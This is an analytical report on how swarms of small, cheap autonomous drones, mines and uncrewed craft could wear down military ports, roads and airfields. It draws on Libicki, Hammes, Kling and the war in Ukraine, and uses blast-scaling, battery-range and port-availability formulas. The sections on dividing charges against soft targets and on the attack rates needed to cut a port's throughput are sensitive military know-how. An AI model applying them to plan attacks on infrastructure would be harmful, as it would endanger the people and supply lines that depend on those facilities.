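# Small autonomous weapons and the slow attrition of ports, roads and airfields

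## What is the threat to ports, roads and airfields?

Armed forces that fight far from home depend on ports, roads, bridges, railways and airfields. These are called fixed infrastructure because they cannot be moved out of the way of an attack. Through most of the twentieth century, closing one took bombers, missiles or a large minefield. In the war in Ukraine since 2022, and the war that the United States and Israel fought with Iran in 2026, small uncrewed machines that carry explosives came into daily use as a cheaper means of attack. They are made in great numbers and sometimes find part of the way to a target themselves. One does little harm to a harbour or runway, but repeated attacks over a long campaign could force the defender to spend more and more of each day searching, repairing and waiting. Wearing an opponent down through many small losses, without a decisive blow, is usually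 called attrition.

### From the home base to the front

The United States is a good example because it plans to fight on other continents and publishes more about its military transport than most countries. General Randall Reed heads US Transportation Command, which moves American forces around the world. His *Statement of General Randall Reed* (2026) to the Senate says that over 85% of US combat power is in the continental United States. The heavy part of it goes abroad by ship. *Evaluation of U.S. Navy Efforts to Recapitalize Surge Sealift Vessels* (DoD OIG, 2025), an audit by the US Department of Defense's inspector general, puts the share of Army and Marine Corps combat unit equipment that travels by sea at roughly 90%. *The Surge Sealift Fleet* (GAO, 2017), by Congress's auditors, puts the share at more than 90% for all military cargo, including fuel.

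Units travel by road and rail from their home bases to a seaport, where their vehicles drive up a stern ramp into a roll-on/roll-off ship, much as cars board a ferry. The government keeps a reserve fleet of these ships to carry much of the first wave, and each must be ready to deploy within five or ten days of an order. Reed explained that, under a standing agreement with commercial lines, private ships would provide nearly 20% of the dry cargo capacity for moving forces overseas in wartime and over 95% of the ocean capacity for keeping them supplied.

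Aircraft carry whatever cannot wait for a ship. Reed's 2025 testimony, *Statement of General Randall Reed*, listed 52 C-5M and 223 C-17 transports. The military needs them most for outsize cargo early in a war against a near-equal opponent, because the airliners it can call up from private carriers cannot take such loads. Transport aircraft also make up the difference when ships cannot meet demand, so delays at a port soon crowd airfields.

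At the destination, equipment moves in the reverse order, from ship to quay to train or lorry. The US Army's *Army logistics projects power through the Port of Setúbal* describes one ship that docked in Portugal with over 750 pieces of equipment from a single armoured brigade. Army Technology's *Military corridor expedites transport of armoured vehicles to Poland* (2024) reports that the US Army unloaded hundreds of armoured vehicles at two Dutch ports in October 2024. Many of them then set off for Poland by road and rail, along a corridor that Germany, the Netherlands and Poland had agreed on that February.

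Civilians do a good deal of this work. NATO acknowledges that commercial providers supply much of what allied forces need, and armies in Europe share tracks, roads and vehicles with civilians. The European Commission's *Joint Communication to the European Parliament and the Council on Military Mobility* (2025) lists this sharing as one cause of delay and adds that flatbed wagons and ferries fit for military use are scarce.

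### Why these places are exposed

Any map shows where a port or runway is. It was once harder for an attacker to learn what was there on a given day, but commercial satellite images have made this much easier. *A Tale of Big Air Bases and Fat Targets*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, reports that during the 2026 war with Iran even private citizens could track American aircraft parked within Iran's reach.

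Many units also share a few sites. *Operational Imperative* (Lynch, Costello and colleagues, 2023) describes a US Air Force that operates from a small number of very large, fixed airfields. This makes sense in peacetime because one big base needs only one fuel store and one set of workshops, but it also means that a single attack or alarm interrupts everybody's work at once. A research summary from RAND, the policy institute where Lynch and colleagues work, concludes that air bases have always been priority targets in war and that there is no simple or cheap way to defend them.

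Some transport links are easier to bypass than others. The American highway network that planners reserve for defence use is about 64,000 miles long, according to Reed's 2025 testimony, and a lorry driver who finds one road closed can usually take another. An armoured convoy has less choice, because any new route needs bridges that can bear its weight and tunnels that its loads can fit through. In *What is Military Mobility*, the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) counts 500 "hotspot projects" that need work along the four corridors the EU has marked out for large military movements.

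Rerouting is also slow, even in peacetime. The European Commission reports that some EU members ask for 45 days' notice before a military transport crosses their border, and that arranging a safe route for abnormally large loads sometimes takes many weeks. The Commission has proposed an emergency procedure that the member states' governments could switch on within 48 hours. It would shorten the paperwork but would not change the bridges.

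Ports are the hardest of the three to improvise. A large ship needs deep water, a long quay and either cranes or room for a ramp, and ammunition ships also need specialised terminals. The US Army has designated 18 commercial seaports as crucial for large deployments, but the ships that serve them are old and few. In early 2025 the median age of the 46 roll-on/roll-off ships in the government's reserve was 47 years, and the DoD OIG found that the Navy had bought only 7 of the 26 or so used vessels it had planned to add. A ship waiting outside a closed harbour is out of service, so delay at one port reduces the capacity of the whole fleet even if no ship is damaged.

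### Raids and attrition

A raid aims to destroy something valuable in one blow. In Operation Spider Web, in June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russia's bomber bases with small drones it had smuggled deep into the country. CEPA rates the damage as greater than any Iran did to American bases with missiles and drones the following spring. A raid like this depends on surprise, and a second is harder because the victim has by then moved its aircraft, posted more guards and started searching lorries.

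The aim of attrition is to reduce throughput, the amount of cargo, vehicles or flights that a facility handles in a given time. A port that stops work every other day while crews search the water for explosives loses about half its throughput, even if it loses no cranes. Each attack or alarm, including a false one, adds to clearance time, the hours needed to search, make safe, repair and reopen. Analysts can assess a raid by counting wrecks, but to assess a campaign of attrition they have to compare the tonnage that got through with the tonnage that the forces at the far end used. They can learn little about either from photographs of damage.

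The same reasoning applies to air bases. The Mitchell Institute (2026), an American think tank on air power, points out that cheap drones do serious harm not only when they hit an aircraft, but also when they disrupt launches or lead commanders to give up part of the mission to protect the base. If a squadron flies half its missions because its mechanics spent the morning in shelters, the drones have done harm even if they damaged nothing.

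Raids and attrition overlap in practice, since an attacker who raids often enough is conducting attrition. The distinction still matters when the defender chooses a remedy. Alert guards and strong shelters help most against a raid, while the number of repair crews and the size of the stocks at the far end may matter more against attrition. Reed made a related point to the Senate, saying that the growing threat of damage to transport fleets and infrastructure demands greater capacity for repair.

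### The kinds of device

Most of the weapons covered in this report fly. The smallest in common use are quadcopters and similar craft, which a pilot steers by watching video from an onboard camera on a screen or through goggles. Soldiers call them FPV ("first-person view") drones. They have a short range and carry small charges, which can destroy a vehicle or a parked aircraft but do little damage to a concrete runway. Zagorodnyuk (2026), in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, writes that Ukraine reportedly made and deployed 4 million drones in 2025, the vast majority of them this kind. He also credits drone units, about 20% of Ukraine's force, with more than 80% of enemy casualties. That casualty figure comes from an advocate, as Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine's defence minister from 2019 to 2020, argues that drones amount to a revolution in warfare.

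One-way attack drones are larger uncrewed aircraft that carry an explosive and blow up when they hit their target. Iran pioneered the long-range type with its Shahed series. Russia has launched such drones at Ukraine by the hundred since late 2022, and by early 2026 it was sending almost a thousand on some nights.

Mid-range strike drones are a newer class between the quadcopter and the Shahed, and Zagorodnyuk says they operate roughly 30 to 300 kilometres from the front. Supply depots, reserves and the roads that feed an army lie in that band, including the road to Crimea that Ukrainian drones attacked in 2026. Armies have long tried to cut an enemy's supplies there with crewed aircraft and long-range missiles, but both are expensive and scarce, and the aircraft are vulnerable to air defences. Zagorodnyuk sees persistence as the drones' advantage, because they let a force without control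 of the air keep up pressure for months, which amounts to attrition, though he does not use the word.

Other devices operate on land, on the water or underwater. Uncrewed boats carry explosives against ships and harbour works, and Ukraine has used them effectively. Uncrewed underwater craft are following. On land, both sides in Ukraine use ground robots to bring up supplies, scout and attack. Mines are far older than any of these. A mine lies still until a target or a command triggers it. Mines can close a port even if none explodes, because once a harbour master suspects they are in the channel, ships stay put until somebody has checked.

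### How much the machine does alone

In this field, an "autonomous" device carries out at least part of its attack, such as navigating, waiting or choosing a target, without a human steering it. The definition covers machines with very different abilities.

With plain remote control, a pilot steers the drone for the whole flight, by radio or through a thin optical fibre that unwinds behind it. With a programmed route, a person enters the destination before launch, and the drone flies there by satellite navigation and its own instruments. With some drones, a pilot finds the target and marks it on the screen, and software then holds the aim for the last stretch, when jamming often cuts the radio link. The most autonomous machines would search an area, recognise a type of target through their sensors and attack it without further human approval.

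Simple forms of autonomy can be enough to attack fixed infrastructure. A quay does not move, so a drone on a programmed route can reach it without recognising anything. Lorries, ships and parked aircraft can move, so to hit them the attacker needs a pilot who can see the target or software that can recognise it. This is one reason facilities and the traffic that uses them face somewhat different threats.

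Mines fit the scale badly because a machine can act without people long before it can judge well. Nobody steers a mine or approves its explosion, which would put it among the most autonomous weapons, but it responds only to simple triggers such as weight, magnetism, noise or pressure.

In 2026 most drones still depended on a person. Zagorodnyuk wrote that April that fully autonomous weapons were immature and often performed below expectations, and that much of the intelligence in drone warfare still came from pilots and their teams. His caution is more persuasive because he has no motive to play the technology down. Some of the most striking progress has extended human control. Russia, for example, steered long-range drones in real time over Starlink, the commercial satellite internet service, until Ukraine managed to restrict that use in February 2026. However, many long-range one-way drones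 fly a programmed route with no pilot, so a person controls them only by choosing the destination. Zagorodnyuk also describes heavy investment in target recognition and in navigation without satellites, and drone designs that change within months or even weeks, so his assessment may not hold for long.

### Could a weaker side immobilise a stronger one?

*Drone Disruption* (2026), an editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, argues that cheap, precise, long-range weapons let states without a traditional air force reach targets that distance once protected. Reaching a port is much easier than closing it. To immobilise a large army, a weaker opponent would have to keep the supplies arriving through the army's ports, airfields and roads below what the army consumes until its stocks ran out, while the defenders repaired damage, found other routes and shot down what they could. The weaker side's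 task is easier in one respect, because it needs only to stop movement, not to advance, and the fighting in Ukraine has so far favoured whoever is trying to stop movement. Several forecasters, including Martin Libicki and T. X. Hammes, also expect weapons to become smaller, cheaper and more numerous, which would make a long campaign easier to sustain. Could such a campaign, using devices that each do little harm, halt a much stronger force, or would it only slow that force and make its supply more expensive?

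## Why might weapons become smaller, slower and harder to see?

Most of the reasoning behind this forecast is older than the drones that have made it familiar. In *The Small and the Many* (1994), Martin Libicki, then a senior fellow at the US National Defense University, predicted that tanks, warships and crewed aircraft would give way to vast numbers of cheap sensors and small projectiles, a stage he called "fire-ant warfare". Later writers added arguments about cost and distance, but they too wrote mostly about armed forces fighting each other. The whole progression, from small weapons to slow ones to the gradual wearing down of a port or runway, remains a hypothesis drawn from several people's work, and nobody seems to have set it out in one text.

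### Finding gets cheaper than hiding

Every vehicle has a signature, which is the heat, sound, radio, radar or visual trace that sensors can detect. Hiding the vehicle requires suppressing that trace so that a sensor can't pick it out of the background. Libicki thought that progress in computing helped only the side trying to find the vehicle. Each year, faster chips could extract fainter signals at a lower price, but nothing comparable made the signals easier to suppress. He compared hiding with cleaning up pollution, where the first half of a waste stream is easy to remove and each further halving is harder. He granted that stealth aircraft worked, but new stealth techniques were not getting cheaper.

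Libicki then argued that any object can be detected. It has mass, takes up space and disturbs the air or water it moves through, so a net of sensors placed close enough together will eventually catch it. He admitted that such a net might cost more than it was worth. His practical advice was only to bet against stealth, in the long run, for anything large enough to carry a person.

Once a sensor has found something, a guided weapon can usually hit it. Ports and airfields are especially vulnerable because they stay in the same place. Libicki thought the attacker would probably win a contest over large, fixed targets above ground, because the target is bigger than the missile and the attacker shoots first and can send more missiles than the defence can stop, many of them cheap decoys. He expected people with such targets to disperse them, put them in very hard bunkers or keep moving them. An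 air force can protect its aircraft by scattering them, but a port authority has no similar way to protect a harbour.

The aircraft that find targets are also large. Libicki wrote that radar aircraft are slow, easy to see and "radiate like Christmas trees", and he expected even fairly backward countries to start shooting at them. An army that lost them would have to track the battlefield with millions of small sensors, each too cheap to be worth a missile. Weapons would get cheaper too. He estimated that guidance and control made up as much as 90% of the cost of a precision weapon. A projectile that received its target's position from nearby sensors could use much simpler guidance, so the same budget would buy many more.

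A device that moves or transmits reveals its position, so most of Libicki's devices would lie still and listen. He imagined sensors that might sit buried for years until a signal activated them, and he gave mines as a good example of a weapon that needs no crewed vehicle to carry it into battle. He thought such devices would threaten airlift, sealift and stocks stored abroad, which are among the largest and slowest things that armed forces own. He saw a particular risk for the United States, which helps its allies across oceans.

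Libicki's small machines were mostly sensors, however. He pictured sensors the size of bottle caps but projectiles the size of Coke bottles, and he expected warheads and engines to shrink only somewhat, because the chemistry of explosives and fuels improves slowly. His ants waited for targets that moved through them, such as tanks, aircraft and ships. He wrote that each side would be able to bombard the other's civilian infrastructure with relative ease, and that war might come to resemble a mutual siege. But he considered sieges slow and uncertain, and he noted that societies had always proved surprisingly resilient under air attack.

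Applying the argument about tanks to ports also raises a problem, because if sensors improve faster than concealment, they get better at finding small devices too. Libicki's ants survive because there are many of them and each is worth little, and he wrote that some would need no stealth at all. A sensor net dense enough to catch a small object would be far too expensive across an ocean, but around a harbour the defender has to cover only a few square kilometres, can keep the net there for years and can run it on mains power. An attacker's device therefore needs the most concealment near the harbour, where the defender can search most closely.

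The difficulty of hunting small machines also favours the attacker. Libicki doubted that one side could profitably send its own to hunt the other's. A hunter must move and carry extra sensors, so it costs more than a device that stays still. The search would be very slow, and confirming that an area was safe would be harder still, so a port would take a long time to clear.

### Cheap, numerous and close by

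*Expeditionary Operations in the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (Hammes, 2017) updated this argument, mainly by adding the effect of falling prices. T. X. Hammes, who served in the US Marine Corps for 30 years, writes about what he calls the small, smart and many. Civilian industry had made navigation, cameras and computing cheap enough for almost anyone to buy, and 3D printing was doing the same for airframes. He cited researchers who had printed a drone in a day and added a mobile phone to make an $800 autonomous aircraft. He calculated that a small factory with 100 fast printers could make 10,000 drone bodies a day. The bodies would still need motors and batteries, and assembly and shipment would limit output, so the figure is a better indication of falling costs than of likely production.

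Vernon argues in *Imagining the Drone Air Force* that drones are not automatically cheaper than the helicopters or spy planes they replace, and that the best way to make them cheaper is to cut their size and complexity radically. On this account, the pressure to make drones smaller comes as much from cost as from enemy radar.

Hammes also saw a threat to the whole supply line, including the rear areas that American forces were used to finding safe. He expected long-range, relatively cheap autonomous drones to endanger the air and sea ports where troops arrive, and perhaps those from which they leave. He asked how the military would protect its air bases, maintenance sites and supply centres against thousands of drones at once, and how it would protect fuel and ammunition lorries on the move.

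The clearest link to fixed infrastructure is in Hammes (2020), who argued in *Key Technologies and the Revolution of Small, Smart, and Cheap* that the new weapons would generally favour the defender. A defender waiting in a city or underground need not emit anything until the moment of firing, while an attacker has to move and so produces a signature. He made an exception for major military bases, because their physical and electronic signatures are too large to hide even when they are on the defensive. If he is right, a large airfield is exposed to detection as an advancing tank is, even though it never moves.

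A larger force can make up for much lower quality. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes a RAND analysis in which 950 cheap drones fight 300 advanced ones. Each advanced drone can kill nine of the enemy for every one lost, but the cheap side wins. The underlying model dates from the First World War, and the figures fit what is now called Lanchester's square law. Under that law, a force's strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. The advanced side scores 9 × 300², or 810,000. The cheap side scores 1 × 950², or 902,500, and should finish the battle with about 300 drones left. It would have won with any number of drones above 900.

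Lanchester's square law squares the number of weapons because both sides shoot. A force that loses a machine early also loses all the shots it would have fired later. A runway does not shoot back, so ten hits do roughly ten times the damage of one, and the effect of each hit matters as much as the number of hits. Large numbers still help an attacker exhaust the guns and interceptors around the runway, but they can't make up for charges too weak to damage it.

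Arnold Kling, an economist and newsletter writer who stresses that he is no military expert, argued that small machines cannot cover long distances quickly, so their user must first bring them close to the enemy. The machines must know their position relative to the target without revealing it, because an enemy who can locate a small machine can easily destroy it. They must also come in large numbers. Kling warned that a country with large machines might answer an attack by small ones with massive retaliation, and he did not believe that small machines could yet win by surprise.

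*Small Machine Warfare, Revisited*, a second post by Kling, written after Israel attacked Hezbollah in 2024 with explosives hidden in pagers, describes a trade-off. To get inside an enemy's facilities, a robot should be as small as possible, perhaps the size of a coin. But to operate on its own for long periods, mostly silent and without satellite navigation, it needs a lot of battery and computing power, and Kling guessed that it might have to be nearly as large as a person. This trade-off is a problem for predictions of tiny weapons that can operate alone for long periods.

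### The argument applied to ports, roads and airfields

Sensors and guided weapons make large attackers easy to find and destroy, so a force attacking fixed infrastructure may turn to small, cheap machines. Small machines have short ranges, so someone would have to carry them close to the target, or they would have to travel slowly. A slow weapon can't catch a jet in flight, but it can reach a port or road junction and wait for vehicles to arrive. Each device would do little damage, so the attacker would send many over a long period, and the defender would have to search and repair after each one. As the defender's sensors improved, the attacker would make the next generation smaller and quieter.

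The Cipher Brief (2026) comes close to describing slow attrition when it presents today's wars as thousands of small hits that wear an opponent down, with the advantage going to whichever side can keep up the pressure. Its example is Russia's drone bombardment of Ukraine, but those drones are about three and a half metres long, and people on the ground can hear their engines.

*Drone Wars Endgame*, an online essay, comes closer to the idea of a weapon that waits. It describes an army made entirely of autonomous flying machines, each too cheap to be worth a good missile. The missile-carrying drones spend most of their time hidden on the ground and take off only when another drone has found a target. Even this army needs a larger, more expensive drone to bring fuel and ammunition, because big aircraft carry cargo more efficiently than small ones. The essay concerns conventional armies, and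 logistics is the hard part of its design.

### What a small charge can do

Blast weakens with distance because it spreads through a growing volume of air. The volume of a sphere rises with the cube of its radius, so the energy available per cubic metre falls roughly in proportion to W/R³, where W is the mass of explosive and R is the distance. To get the same pressure from a different charge, the ratio has to stay the same, which means that R grows with the cube root of W. Engineers write this as a scaled distance:

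Z = R / W^(1/3)

The distance at which an explosion produces a given peak pressure grows roughly with the cube root of the charge, so an eighth of the charge produces that pressure at half the distance, and a thousandth produces it at a tenth. If 50 kilograms of explosive, about what a Shahed carries, broke a certain kind of window at 200 metres, then 50 grams would break it at 20 metres.

The distance at which a blast produces a given pressure grows with the cube root of the charge's weight, so a charge with an eighth of the weight reaches half as far and covers a quarter of the area. Eight such charges, placed so that their areas don't overlap, cover twice the area of a single charge of the same total weight. Dividing an explosive into many parts can therefore make sense against soft targets spread over open ground, such as lorries.

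Dividing a large charge into many small ones makes much less sense against thick concrete. The depth of a crater grows roughly with the cube root of the charge, so a charge a thousand times smaller leaves a pit about a tenth as deep. A small blast also pushes for less time, and a heavy slab needs a long push to move it. Concrete resists crushing well, reinforcing steel holds the cracked pieces together, and the ground beneath a runway carries much of the load. A thousand small pits may contain about as much broken concrete as one large crater, but none of them goes through the slab. Stronger explosives help only modestly for the same reason, since doubling the power extends the reach of a blast by about a quarter.

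*The Drone Revolution?* (2022), from the naval blog Naval Gazing, argues against the idea of a drone revolution by working out what a drone would need to replace a modern fighter-bomber against fixed targets. Some of those targets are hard to destroy even with accurate hits, so the drone needs a payload of at least 500 pounds. It also has to fly a couple of hundred miles, move fast enough that the defence can't easily shoot it down, and find its way at night, in bad weather and through jamming. A drone that meets these requirements amounts to a Tomahawk cruise missile, which the US Navy has had for decades. The blog argues more generally that the mission sets the requirements, and that using a drone doesn't make the mission easier.

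The cube-root law holds well for breaking a quay or a bridge pier, but less well for stopping the traffic that uses them. Cranes, vehicles and people are much softer than pavement, and an attacker who only wants to cause delay may never need to break the concrete. A campaign of small charges might therefore still work, but only by damaging the softer parts of a facility or by making people lose time searching and repairing it.

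### Small bodies and small batteries

The range of an electric aircraft follows from a simple balance between the energy it carries and the drag it has to overcome:

range = (e × f × η × L/D) / g

Here e is the energy in a kilogram of battery, f is the share of the aircraft's weight that is battery, η is the fraction of the battery's energy that the motor and propeller turn into useful work, L/D is the ratio of lift to drag, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The aircraft's size does not appear in the formula, but it affects some of these terms. The viscosity of air has more effect on a very small wing, which lowers L/D, and tiny motors waste more of their energy as heat, which lowers η.

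A good lithium battery holds about 0.9 megajoules per kilogram. If it makes up 30% of the weight of an aircraft with a lift-to-drag ratio of 10 and an efficiency of 60%, the range is about 165 kilometres. With a lift-to-drag ratio of 3 and an efficiency of 30%, which is more like what a very small craft can manage, the range drops to about 25 kilometres. Quadcopters do worse than winged aircraft because they use power just to stay up. Naval Gazing puts their range at low double-digit miles at most. Petrol yields more than ten times as much useful work per kilogram as a battery, even after engine losses, so long-range drones burn fuel. However, petrol engines are noisy and hard to make small.

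Small aircraft also fly slowly, which makes it harder for them to cope with wind. For craft of the same shape, flying speed falls with the square root of length, so one that is a hundredth as long flies at about a tenth of the speed. A drone that cruises at 25 metres per second can fly into a strong breeze of 10 metres per second, but the same breeze would carry away an insect-sized one that flies at 2 or 3.

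Endurance falls more steeply with size for a device that waits. The space for a battery shrinks with the cube of a device's length, but a radio, a camera and a computer draw about as much power in a small box as in a large one. A device half as long therefore has an eighth of the energy and runs for about an eighth of the time. This gives Kling's trade-off a physical basis. His estimate of a human-sized robot is probably too pessimistic for simple tasks, though, since a plain trigger uses almost no power, and mines have remained live for decades. Looking, deciding and moving use up the battery, so a small device can wait a long time or carry out complex tasks much more easily than it can do both.

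One way around these limits is to carry small machines on large ones. In *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, Tsiporah Fried lists "mother drones", which carry smaller drones forward and release them, among the types in use in Ukraine. Fried is a visiting fellow at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, and writes from a French perspective. A carrier solves the problem of range, but its size exposes it to attack, which small weapons were supposed to avoid. Libicki had already noticed that any vehicle that delivers the small parts is as good a target as the vehicles they are meant to fight.

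### The price of going slowly

Slow movement makes a device quieter and cooler, but it also exposes the device for longer to rain, frost, mud, wildlife, mechanical failure and search parties. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 90 kilometres in half an hour, while a machine creeping forward one kilometre a day takes three months.

Suppose a slow machine takes 90 days to reach its target and has a 2% chance of being lost each day. Its chance of arriving is 0.98^90, or about 16%. The attacker must then send about six machines for each one that arrives, so each arrival costs about six times the price of one machine. At a daily loss rate of 5%, the chance of arriving drops to about 1%, and the attacker needs about a hundred machines. These rates are only illustrations, but they show how sensitive a slow campaign is to modest improvements in the defender's searches. A fast drone faces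 a much higher risk per minute, but for only half an hour.

Slow machines have done poorly on land so far. Fried reports that the few armed ground robots in Ukraine have had only a marginal effect. Rough ground near the front slows them down, and drones overhead easily spot and destroy them, even though they move slowly and sit low to the ground.

Water suits slow travel because it supports the machine's weight and blocks light and radio. Hammes pointed to underwater gliders, which move forward by rising and sinking and use very little energy. One from Rutgers University crossed the Atlantic without refuelling. Gliders like these cost about $100,000 each when he wrote, and engineers at Michigan Technological University hoped to cut that to about $10,000. They leave hardly any signature, but they are about as long as a person, so they fit the forecast of slower and harder-to-see weapons but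 not of smaller ones.

### Robots the size of insects

In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 most flying weapons would be tiny, some as small as insects. Kling judges that this was much too early but pointed in the right direction. Laboratories had made some progress by 2025. In January of that year engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported a flying robot, lighter than a paperclip, that could hover for about 1,000 seconds, more than a hundred times longer than earlier machines of its kind, though it drew its power through a wire. Two months later a team at the University of California, Berkeley, showed an untethered flyer less than a centimetre across that weighed 21 milligrams. It had no battery and could fly only inside the magnetic field that drove its rotor.

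Crawling is easier than flying because the ground carries the weight. In 2020 researchers at the University of Southern California demonstrated an 88-milligram crawling robot that carried its own methanol fuel. It moved slowly and lacked the sensors it would need to find its way across a country. In June 2025 Chinese state television showed a mosquito-sized drone from the military's National University of Defense Technology, which its makers presented as a reconnaissance tool. The broadcast gave little evidence of how far the drone could fly outdoors.

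None of these machines was close to carrying a useful explosive over a useful distance. The scaling laws suggest that this is because very small machines can still gather information but cannot carry much energy. Vernon mentions scout drones that weigh only grams, which better cameras and electronics made possible. An army could use a one-gram camera to see which ship has docked, but a gram of explosive would barely mark the quay. If insect-sized robots come to matter for ports and airfields, they will probably be used first for spying, the role Libicki gave most of his ants.

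### What armies have built so far

Events near the front in Ukraine have followed Libicki's forecast quite closely, though he expected most elements of the new battlefield to arrive by 2010, more than a decade too early. Large, slow, expensive drones such as the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 destroyed armoured columns early in the war, but Russian air defences then drove them away. According to Fried, they now mostly watch the Black Sea. Small drones that cost a few hundred to a few thousand euros and typically have a range of about 15 kilometres replaced them, and made it nearly impossible for troops or vehicles to stay hidden.

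Most supply routes lie beyond the reach of small drones, so attackers' recent gains there have come largely from machines that fly further. In the Atlantic Council interview *Small, smart, many and cheaper* (2024), Hammes said he was surprised by how quickly Ukraine had adapted, citing cheap wooden drones, built by carpenters, that could fly 750 kilometres with a fairly substantial payload. Both these and the mid-range strike drones that hit traffic on the R-280, the highway to Crimea, in 2026 have become cheaper, but they are bigger than the quadcopters at the front.

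The forecasters also do not agree that weapons in general are slowing down. Part of Hammes's 2020 chapter covers hypersonic weapons, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound, and he named airfields and seaports among the fixed facilities they threaten. In the Atlantic Council interview, he also expected Turkey to export a stealthy, jet-powered drone. Rich countries will probably buy both fast weapons and cheap slow ones, and use each where it works best.

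Weapons that wait for a target are the best evidence for the "slower" part of the forecast. Mines already do what the hypothesis requires, and they give off almost no signature. Fried lists mine-laying drones among the newer types in Ukraine, so drones can now place weapons that wait. In 2017, Hammes expected that drones would become able to hide near a target until a set time or until they recognised something worth attacking. The small drones that Ukraine smuggled into Russia for Operation Spider Web support Kling's point that small machines need someone to carry them close to their targets, but they attacked in one sudden raid.

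### What the sceptics get right

Naval Gazing published its argument six weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and returned to it in a 2023 postscript. The author conceded having framed the argument around war at sea and in the air, with too little thought for ground troops, who gained abilities from drones that they had never had in the missile age. In a reply to a reader, the author also accepted that drones had given countries such as Iran and Azerbaijan something the United States had had for a couple of decades. The author stood by the rest of the argument.

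The requirement that a drone be fast has held up less well than the requirement for its warhead. Shahed-type drones are slow, and defenders shoot down between 70% and 90% of them, according to Fried. If Russia launches a thousand in a night, between 100 and 300 still get through at those rates. An attacker who can afford to lose most of the weapons does not need each one to survive. Whether the attacker can afford it depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what each side has to spend.

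Fried objects more broadly that drones are a tactical revolution that has not yet become a strategic one. Neither side in Ukraine has won a breakthrough through drones alone, but a breakthrough is a poor test of attrition. She also considers long-range one-way drones ineffective against hardened infrastructure because their warheads are relatively small. This is consistent with the cube-root law, but much of what supplies an army is not hardened. The Japan Times (2025) lists moving trains, ammunition stores, oil refineries, ships and ports among the targets that Ukraine has destroyed with drones, though "destroyed" is a loose word for a port.

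Fried's point about the pace of change is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. She reports that drones in Ukraine need software updates every four to six weeks to keep ahead of jamming and other countermeasures. A machine that spent three months moving slowly towards an airfield would miss two or three updates unless it broke radio silence to receive them. The problem is worst for slow devices that rely on complex software. A simple mine avoids it because it has little software to go out of date.

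Libicki listed his own doubts at the end of *The Mesh and the Net*, the longer paper from which his chapter comes. Powerful microwave weapons might disable small electronics in large numbers. Some sensors need very cold liquids to work and may never fit into a small device. Established weapons and institutions are hard to displace, and he repeated a rule of thumb that something new has to be ten times better to do it. He also worried that artificial intelligence might go on disappointing people. That last doubt has faded most, since by 2019 Hammes could cite seven commercial drones that recognised a person and followed them. The remaining limits are mostly physical, such as the energy a battery can hold and the force of a gram of explosive, which better software can't increase.

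## How does steady damage close a facility?

The effect of many short closures on a port depends on how often the attacker gets through and how quickly the defender reopens it. A short formula connects the two.

### Damage against repair

Imagine a port that closes after every successful attack. Let λ (the Greek letter lambda) be the number of successful attacks per day and r the clearance time in days. If attacks come at random, the port stays open for 1/λ days on average before the next one closes it for r days. Availability, the share of time the port is open, is the open part of this cycle divided by the whole cycle:

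A = (1/λ) / (1/λ + r) = 1 / (1 + λr)

Suppose ten devices a day head for the port and the defences stop 90% of them. On average, one a day gets through, so λ = 1. If each hit closes the port for six hours, a quarter of a day, then r = 0.25 and the port is open 80% of the time (A = 1/1.25).

If the defences stop 95% of devices, λ halves and availability rises to 89%. Cutting each closure to three hours has the same effect, because availability depends only on the product of λ and r. In this model, faster repairs that halve r therefore raise availability exactly as much as better guns that halve λ. Raising the interception rate from 90% to 95% halves the number of devices that get through, just as raising it from 50% to 75% does, although the first improvement sounds smaller.

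| Share stopped, of ten devices a day | 12-hour closures | 6-hour closures | 3-hour closures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 91% open | 95% open | 98% open |
| 95% | 80% open | 89% open | 94% open |
| 90% | 67% open | 80% open | 89% open |
| 65% | 36% open | 53% open | 70% open |

These interception rates are realistic for one-way attack drones. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that around 90% of Russia's Shahed-type drones failed to reach their targets. *Austin Vernon on drones and defense (from my email)* (Vernon 2024) put the rate at about 98% for drones that had to cross much of Ukraine, but at only 60% to 70% for those aimed at places nearer the front, such as the port city of Odesa, where defenders have less time and space to react.

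Slowing a port is much easier than closing it. If one device in ten gets through and each hit closes the port for six hours, an attacker needs 10 devices a day to cut availability to 80%, 40 to cut it to 50% and 360 to cut it to 10%. Each additional device reduces availability by less because the port is more often already closed when it arrives.

That result assumes that an attack on a closed port adds no work. If every hit instead adds six hours to the queue of a single repair crew, availability is 1 − λr. At one hit a day this gives 75%, close to the 80% of the simple formula. At four hits a day the simple formula still gives 50%, but the single crew never catches up and the port stays closed. A second crew that can work at the same time adds little availability when hits are rare, but much more as the rate approaches four a day.

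Evidence from civilian repair also suggests that r is not constant. *Recovery Coupling in Multilayer Networks* (2020) compared the number of outages with the number of repairs at utilities. At most of them, repairs were proportional to outages 95% of the time, but not during extreme events. In the paper's model, damage to one network can slow repairs in another. A port has the same weakness if its repair crews depend on a damaged road or power line. If clearance time in the example doubled to 12 hours, availability would drop from 80% to 67% even with no extra hits.

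### False alarms, detours and drivers who leave

People stop work for alarms as well as for explosions. If a port has f alarms a day without a hit and each stops work for s days, the formula becomes:

A = 1 / (1 + λr + fs)

Suppose that, in the original example, each of the nine drones the defences shoot down still sends dockworkers to shelter for half an hour. That adds 4.5 hours, so fs is about 0.19 and availability falls from 80% to 70%. Even if the defences shot down all ten drones, the port would be open only 83% of the time. Beyond a certain point, the defender gains more by shortening alarms than by shooting down more drones. More sensitive detectors may not help, because they also react to more birds and fishing boats.

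Spare routes reduce the effect of closures. If two roads are each open 80% of the time and close independently, both are closed only 4% of the time. Some traffic can therefore move 96% of the time, but all of it can do so only if either road can carry the full load. If each road can carry only half, the pair still averages 80% of its full capacity. The closures are also not independent if the attacker hits both roads on the same night or if the roads share a bridge. *Easily repairable networks* (Farr, 2014) showed mathematically that a designer can build a network to survive any number of repeated attacks for a modest increase in repair cost, but few armies choose the layout of the roads they fight along.

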